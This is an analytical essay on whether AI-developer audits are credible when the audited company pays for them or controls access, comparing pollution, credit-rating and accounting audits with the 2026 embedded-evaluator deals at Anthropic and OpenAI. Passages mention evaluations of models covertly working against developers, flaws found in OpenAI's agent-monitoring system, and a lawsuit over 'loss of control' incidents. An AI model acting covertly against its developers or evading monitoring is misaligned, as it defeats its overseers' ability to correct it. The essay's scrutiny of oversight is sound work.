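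A shared background is weak evidence that an assessor will hide a company's failure. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is evidence to the contrary, and anyone who understands frontier models well has probably worked with people at the companies. Shared assumptions about which questions matter are a greater concern. If the assessor and the company both think mainly about losing control of AI, they may pay too little attention to fraud or to chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers, and neither would notice the omission.

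Selling shares or waiting a year won't change an assessor's outlook. A panel of affected people could help by choosing some of the questions, and a second team could repeat part of the work. That team might come from aviation safety or hospital inspection, with AI specialists to explain the technical evidence. If it reached the same conclusions as METR, readers would worry much less about METR's social ties.

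## Evidence from industries where the audited firm pays

Rules about how assessors are selected and paid are based on the prediction that assessors will report fewer problems if the audited company chooses and pays them. Researchers have been able to test this because pollution auditors, credit analysts, accountants and factory inspectors have worked under that arrangement for decades.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

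The best test comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

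*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while collecting the required samples at a textile plant and analysing them in a laboratory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Because the fee was so low, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

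The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They used a lottery to move 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things at once.

| Change | How it worked | Separate evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant | None |
| Payment | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | None |
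| Back-checks | Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced | Tentative: auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants after a back-check |
| Bonus, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000 | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19 per cent of the back-check readings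 were in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

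Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent reduction across air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

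The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, but many stayed above the limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

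This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, although people often have it in mind when they want to change how AI auditors are paid. The lottery, the central fund and the back-checks all began together. The fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so auditors could afford to do the work and had more to lose if the regulator excluded them. The bonus is easier to assess because it started a year later, although no control group received the rest of the package without it.

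Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can still win work by being lenient. Even when auditors are assigned by lottery, a plant can bribe its auditor if nobody checks the audits. This reasoning is persuasive, and it suggests that changing only who pays would probably achieve much less than the full reform.

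Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software to choose them. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reports that the new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work. India's national rules of 2025 are less clear. They bar auditors with ties to a project, and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a randomised selection process. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the rules don't mention conflicts arising from payment.

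### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA downwards. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Moody's switched four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P). *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

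A study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 found that Moody's, which issuers paid, at first gave higher ratings than S&P, which investors paid. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P raised ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The higher ratings saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

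This comparison comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, since S&P didn't introduce a lottery or back-checks at the same time. But it doesn't show whether the higher ratings were wrong. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, observes that charging the issuer creates a contractual relationship that could help the agency learn more about the company. Bonsall finds that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies improved relative to investor-paid agencies in how accurately and quickly they predicted defaults. The two results could both be right, because an agency with better information could rank borrowers more accurately and still give slightly inflated ratings to the customers that bring it the most business.

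The ratings that failed in 2008 were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Losses hit the lowest slices first, so the top slice can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how large the top slice could be and still deserve an AAA rating.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one major agency's model with the ratings it actually gave to 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA slice was about 12 percentage points larger than the model allowed. The largest additions went to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, the model would have rated 43 per cent of the deal AAA, but the agency rated 69 per cent AAA. CDOs with larger additions later suffered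 worse downgrades, so the analysts' adjustments probably weren't correcting faults in the model. If the agency had followed its model and its own default-risk standards, the AAA slices would have averaged BBB, a much lower grade.

Griffin and Tang didn't compare paid with unpaid raters, so their results show that ratings were inflated but not why. One possible cause is shopping, in which the bank asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the highest. If shopping were the only cause, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those rated by only one. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that the slices with both ratings defaulted more often. This suggests that the agencies also adjusted their own judgements to match their competitors'.

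*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) provides more recent evidence from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. The rate often rises at some steps on the rating scale and not at others. On a 2005 loan to Walt Disney, a cut from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing extra, while a further cut to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year.

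Herpfer and Maturana found that credit rating agencies were 26 per cent less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would have cost the client one standard deviation more. The effect was larger when the client was potentially more profitable and when that agency's rating determined the interest rate. They compared the same borrowers, and often the same loan, at different times, which makes differences between companies a less likely explanation. The pattern was about as strong in 2016 as in 2001, and it did not weaken after the two largest agencies reached legal settlements with the US government.

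The banks that made these loans partly protected themselves by charging more interest where the agency's conflict was worse. They also sold such loans sooner, and the later buyers demanded much less compensation for the conflict. An expert reader can discount a biased assessment, but most potential readers of an AI audit have less information than a mutual fund.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

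Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in a network of partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen's other clients then left, and the firm went out of business.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which put auditors of listed companies under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit, inspects audit work and can impose fines. The act also limited which other services auditors could sell to their clients and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's directors instead of its managers. But the audited company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to have to change auditors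 regularly, but that Congress did not require it.

The effect of the board's inspections is hard to measure because so much else changed after Enron. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors all fall under the board's authority, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began.

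The governments that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, and an auditor can issue too many warnings out of caution. Still, like the Gujarat evidence on back-checks, the result suggests that paid auditors do better work when someone else may examine it. Inspections could bring about this improvement without changing who paid the auditors.

### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing and electronics brands commission audits of their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before.

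Apart from the influence of money and familiarity, less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. An auditor who was never taught to check that fire exits open can miss a locked one even if she is financially independent. Short and her co-authors had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so they could not be sure how many violations each factory had. Their statistical adjustments help, but factories that pay for their own audits may differ in ways the data don't capture.

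### Bias without dishonesty

The psychologists Max Bazerman and Don Moore and the economist George Loewenstein argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most bad auditing is less deliberate than reporting a reading that was never taken. People who would like to reach a particular conclusion unknowingly accept evidence for it easily and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, especially when the rules leave room for interpretation. Fines and codes of ethics then have a limited effect, because the auditors believe they are being fair.

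In one experiment, 139 professional auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases and judged whether the company's treatment followed the accounting rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts. Imagining a client was enough to shift their judgement, since no real client or fee was involved. But the auditors also had no reputation or licence at risk, so the experiment can't establish how large the effect would be in an actual audit.

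Changing the payer may only change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings favoured the paying investor's position. An investor who already owns a company's bonds, for example, would want the company to be rated highly. The bias was weaker when the rated company's investors were sophisticated, apparently because participants expected closer scrutiny.

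Duflo and colleagues present their experiment in Gujarat as a test of whether bias from an auditor's ties to a client persists under better incentives. Most of the bias disappeared, but the auditors were measuring chemicals in water. Judging whether a safety committee is independent enough is more like the ambiguous accounting cases, and a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

### What can keep a paid auditor honest

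Many paid auditors do good work, and they have reason to. An audit is worth buying only if other people believe it. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients who pay similar fees loses 0.1 per cent of its income when it refuses to approve one client's accounts, but it could lose all of its income after a scandal. Andersen's collapse shows that clients do leave after one. Even under Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

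*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that reputation keeps ratings sound whoever pays, and puts more of the blame for distorted ratings on regulators who rely on them. If a bank can hold less capital against AAA bonds, it wants the AAA rating as much as the seller does, so fewer customers care whether the rating is accurate. Attaching legal benefits to AI audits could have the same effect. However, Herpfer and Maturana found inflated ratings even in ordinary company loans, where agencies had every opportunity to protect their reputations.

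Damage to reputation also comes slowly. In the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points out that credit rating agencies were penalized for bad ratings of collateralized debt obligations years after collecting their fees, and that the penalties never threatened the agencies' survival. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

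Liability gives an auditor a more direct reason to be careful. In 1995 Congress made it harder for American investors to sue over misleading accounts. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan later found that, among companies that went bankrupt, auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble beforehand than they had been before the law changed. Other things changed in those years too, but the timing suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had made auditors more likely to give warnings.

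Long acquaintance with a client can also help, because a new auditor doesn't yet know where the problems are likely to be. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no sign that they became more common after a long relationship. They measured how long the firm had served the client, while the factory study by Short and her co-authors asked whether an individual auditor had visited before, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A firm can replace the people who audit a client but keep its files, which would preserve much of the knowledge and fewer of the friendships. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

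### What carries over to AI developers

No comparable experiment on auditors of AI developers appears to exist. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit regimes in nine other settings, from aviation to financial reporting, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They expect auditors selected by the audited company to be lenient so that it will choose them again. They still think private firms under public oversight could audit governance efficiently, but that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of models. Their comparison describes how the regimes work but does not measure how well they work.

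The incentive to please whoever controls the next job should carry over easily to AI audits, because it doesn't depend on the subject of the audit or on a fee. The forces that restrain paid auditors carry over less easily. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients can afford to lose one, but an AI assessor with four clients of similar size would lose about a quarter of its income if one left.

Few assessors can audit AI developers' governance. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, so there were plenty to draw from in a lottery. A lottery among three or four AI assessors would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but the developer could easily guess which it would get. Regulators might also hesitate to ban a bad assessor if that left only two.

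Back-checks look more promising, at least for verifying facts. A second team could reread the same board minutes, and a false report by the first team would be as obvious as a false pollution reading. However, the second team would need the developer's permission, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers had a regulator's support.

Back-checks would be less effective for judgements about quality, because AI has no settled standards. Gujarat's auditors had a numerical limit for particulates, and accountants have long rulebooks that still leave room for bias. An AI auditor deciding whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" has much more room for it. Back-checks would therefore catch careless or dishonest work but not leniency that the auditors and back-checkers share.

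Harm from AI may also come late or be hard to trace. A default exposes a bad credit rating, and researchers can count defaults. Poor governance at an AI developer might cause no visible harm for years, and if a criminal used one of its models, investigators might not know which model it was. An assessor could therefore keep an excellent reputation long after its work had become poor. An assessor that passed a reckless company might also be lucky and see no harm follow, and readers could not tell that luck from good judgement.

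The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because a regulator was ready to cut off their electricity, and a voluntary audit carries no such threat. Auditors who are more independent would give readers of their reports better information, but the Gujarat evidence gives little reason to expect an AI developer to behave differently unless somebody acts on those reports.

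## Whether an assessor who needs the company's cooperation can be believed

Unlike Gujarat's back-checkers, assessors of AI developers usually need the company's permission, which supports a simple argument for distrusting their reports:

1. Nobody can judge a developer's governance well without seeing its internal records and talking to its staff.
2. The company decides who gets that access.
3. Assessors want access again in the future.
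4. They will therefore soften, narrow or withhold findings that the company would dislike.

If the argument holds, a favourable report tells readers little, because a worse company might have received one too.

### Why assessors need access, and who controls it

Outsiders can judge a developer's published rules, and METR can test some models without their developers' help. Of the 22 risk assessments METR lists, it did three with no company involvement, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. But assessors can't learn who approved a model's release by testing a downloaded copy.

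For its November 2026 study of Anthropic's pace of development, METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A rater working only from published documents could not have made that comparison.

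Companies have less control over access than the argument assumes. A few laws let officials demand it, and courts can order a company to hand over records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Publicity can also change the terms of access. In October Reuters revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR the right to publish without the company's approval. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, though that shift may have begun before the story appeared.

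Assessors value future access. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but it could not have done 19 of those 22 without a company's cooperation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo Research calls its new agreement with OpenAI a first step towards broader access, so it can hope for more access from the company.

A developer can also grant access in stages. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A team in that position has to decide how blunt to be while waiting for another invitation. There is no sign that this team held back,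 and Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry, credits it with revealing the scale of the incident.

### Softening, narrowing and withholding

An assessor softens a finding when it uses milder words than the evidence warrants. If the assessor and the company narrow the audit's scope, they usually do so before the work starts, by agreeing which subjects to leave out. If the company withholds material, it does so at the end, by removing evidence from the report or stopping the assessor from publishing the report.

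Softening is the hardest to detect, because a mild report looks the same whether the evidence was mild or the assessor was timid. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, partly to protect its working relationships. But it has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, in part because the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. In November, METR reported that such an acceleration was under way. Anthropic gave METR more access between the two reports.

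That sequence is evidence against the claim that critics lose access, though it comes from one company and one assessor, and the May review didn't threaten a launch.

Narrowing and withholding are easier to document, because companies write them into agreements and sometimes announce them. The 2026 agreements contain a good deal of both. The argument from dependence is therefore probably right that company control distorts what the public learns, but it overstates the role of assessors' timidity, since even a fearless assessor can't report on a subject that the agreement excludes.

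### What a dependent assessor's verdict is worth

Suppose readers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a developer's safety practice is adequate. An independent assessor is honest but makes mistakes, so it passes 90 per cent of adequate companies and 20 per cent of inadequate ones. An assessor that depends on the company's cooperation passes 98 per cent of adequate companies and 60 per cent of inadequate ones. These figures are invented to illustrate how dependence could make an assessor more lenient with all companies, and especially with inadequate ones.

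The table applies them to 1,000 companies, of which 600 are adequate and 400 are not.

| | Independent assessor | Dependent assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate companies passed | 540 | 588 |
| Inadequate companies passed | 80 | 240 |
| Adequate companies criticised | 60 | 12 |
| Inadequate companies criticised | 320 | 160 |
| Chance that a passed company is adequate | 540 / 620 = 87% | 588 / 828 = 71% |
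| Chance that a criticised company is inadequate | 320 / 380 = 84% | 160 / 172 = 93% |

A pass from the independent assessor raises a reader's confidence that a company is adequate from 60 to 87 per cent. A pass from the dependent assessor raises it only to 71 per cent, because that assessor also passes many inadequate companies. The dependent assessor's criticism is stronger evidence than the independent assessor's. It leaves a reader 93 per cent sure that something is wrong, because the dependent assessor is reluctant to criticise and almost never does so without good cause. But the dependent assessor misses 240 of the 400 inadequate companies, while the independent assessor misses 80.

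The dependent assessor's criticism is stronger evidence of a problem than the independent one's only because it rarely criticises adequate companies. With these figures, it has to criticise fewer than 5 per cent of them to keep that advantage. If it criticised 10 per cent, as the independent assessor does, its criticism would make a reader only 73 per cent sure of a problem. An assessor that added a few complaints to every report to look tough would lose the advantage.

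The absence of a report can also be evidence. Suppose that half of all developers commission a dependent review and that each of them blocks any critical report. If a company announced its review beforehand and no report appears, readers can infer that the assessor criticised it, and the chance that its practice is adequate drops from 60 to 7 per cent. If the company kept the review secret, there might have been no review at all, so the chance drops only to 52 per cent. Announcing a review in advance therefore makes it much harder to hide a critical result. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report didn't face this pressure, since they could withdraw without public notice.

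An assessor's reputation matters here, as it does in accounting, because a well-run company should prefer a strict assessor to a lenient one. A pass from the strict assessor adds 27 points to readers' confidence, compared with 11 from the lenient one. A badly run company would prefer the lenient assessor, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of passing instead of 20. Readers could then treat a company's choice of terms as weak evidence of its practice, since well-run companies also have secrets to protect.

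This only works if readers can tell strict terms from lenient ones. A headline about "independent experts" would look the same in both cases, so an assessor needs to publish its terms along with its conclusions.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

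Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes fairly close to that description. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six embedded researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed beforehand. Infobae reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

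On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the company's description of each one's task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of how it monitors its agents.
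- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to find and correct problems during training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

The table sets the reported terms side by side. Apollo has published its terms in the most detail.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
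|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | One defined task each, or two for METR |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Staff interviews | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, outside excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Transluce may speak to researchers approved in advance; METR's and Goodfire's terms are unclear |
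| Approval of team members | Not reported | Possibly by OpenAI | Possibly by OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not reported |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Goodfire will publish some findings; other terms not reported |
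| Right to state limits | Yes, and to dispute redactions | Yes, including any refusal to confirm a claim | Not reported |

The entries on team members are uncertain because Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can approve each researcher "in many cases" but doesn't say which ones. The article is sharply critical, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A developer can reasonably run security checks on people who will see its source code. It would be more troubling if OpenAI could reject a researcher because of something she had published, so the agreements should list the permitted grounds for refusal.

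Critics say that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have missed, but employees can hardly do that if the company chose them to discuss subjects it had already agreed to.

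OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

The access includes source code, training data and saved versions of unreleased models, which is far more than outside testers usually got a few years ago, but it still isn't what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. METR's own standard for independent experiments is access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements and also say plainly that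 they don't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker promise, without mentioning Altman's.

METR does at least control its method within the limits OpenAI set. It can decide which problems to look for in the chosen training run and change its approach as it learns more. But someone else chose the run, and examining that run alone can't certify the company as a whole.

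Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, it would probably count as first-party assessment. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may suggest independence, but Goodfire could receive another offer.

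All four tasks concern models, tests and monitoring. As described, none covers who at OpenAI can stop a release or whether the board sees the safety results first, which is the biggest gap for anyone interested in governance. Anthropic's agreement does include the company's practices, so METR could in principle investigate such questions there.

Apollo's agreement has a clear advantage over a vague promise of openness because readers know which claims Apollo will test and that they should expect two reports. If only one appears, they can ask about the other. But according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes that genuinely independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

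### Redaction, attestation and the right to state limits

When an assessor can't see or publish something important, the usual remedy is to let it tell readers so. This keeps readers from mistaking a partial review for a complete one, but how much they learn depends on how specific the assessor is allowed to be.

METR has disclosed redactions in varying detail. After its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed three things it had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gave a general assurance that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A reader who trusts METR can rely on both statements, but the GPT-5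 list also shows what kind of evidence is missing.

OpenAI allowed less during a pilot that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers had no right to disclose what OpenAI redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood disclosed this restriction, so readers at least know to be cautious. Both organisations expected more openness in future evaluations.

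Apollo's agreement improves on the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI may also refuse to supply information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These reasons are broad, and an assessor who hasn't seen a document will find it hard to tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

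The agreement has a different rule for what employees say. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the fact independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager asked her to leave a worrying test result out of a report. Apollo could search the records for the original result. If it found nothing, it would need OpenAI to confirm her account before publishing it.

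Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may have misunderstood or be repeating gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes before publication. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over evidence that interviews are good at producing, such as how decisions were really made when nobody wrote them down. If OpenAI refused to attest to a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This would be useful to readers if the report named the subject, as in "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about the reporting of test results," but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

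Assessors could agree on a minimum level of detail before they start. For each item the company withholds, the report would give its subject, the company's reason, and whether seeing it might have changed the conclusion. This would take one line per item and rarely reveal a secret.

### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

The November study was a severe test of these rights. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The study began before the embedded agreement and is separate from it.

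METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, also with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times.

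Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. With inside access, METR calculated 1.9 on the company's own index because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that even METR received substitute codenames for these models, such as "Model 2", instead of their usual names.

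Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's statement on the redactions, which appears in German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

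METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. This makes the problem worse, because a reader who might have taken METR's word for a single clear figure now has to trust its interpretation as well as its honesty.

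Anthropic's defence of its redactions is fairly strong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepts that they make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's main worry is that AI development may accelerate dangerously, so publishing instructions for accelerating it would be perverse. However, a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same explanation. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

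McCandlish also says that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and the conclusions partly support this. Shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR contradicted the impression given by the company's public risk report. Given the invented figures above, such criticism from an assessor that needs access would deserve a lot of weight.

The other main finding, that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before, is harder to classify because it might alarm legislators but please investors. McCandlish also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR's statement that the public report understated the acceleration therefore deserves more weight, since it is hard to see how Anthropic gained from that statement.

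No report from the embedded assessors at either company appears to have followed by late November. METR lists nothing later than 5 November, when it also published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

### Whether several assessors would help

A company might find it hard to influence several assessors at once. If two dependent assessors have the pass rates given above and make mistakes independently of each other, 96 per cent of adequate companies and 36 per cent of inadequate ones would pass both audits. Two passes would raise a reader's confidence that a company is adequate from 60 to 80 per cent, below the 87 per cent that a pass from one independent assessor would give. Three passes from dependent assessors would bring it close to that figure.

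In practice, different assessors' mistakes may not be independent. If the company withholds the same records from three assessors, the second and third reviews add very little. Anthropic's plan to add Accenture's Faculty, and its early talks with Hugging Face, would help most if the new assessors brought different assumptions and examined some of the same questions as METR.

OpenAI's four assessors do different jobs, so they cover more subjects but hardly check one another's work. If Apollo reached a doubtful conclusion about whether a model works against its developers, Transluce's study of OpenAI's tests would probably not expose the mistake. Having a second organisation with the same access recheck the findings would be a cheap improvement.

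The number of people also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that big banks have much larger teams of examiners. Krell is right that six people can't cover a whole company, but they could settle a few well-chosen questions. If Apollo's six researchers all work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them in four months. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had at most 18 on site.

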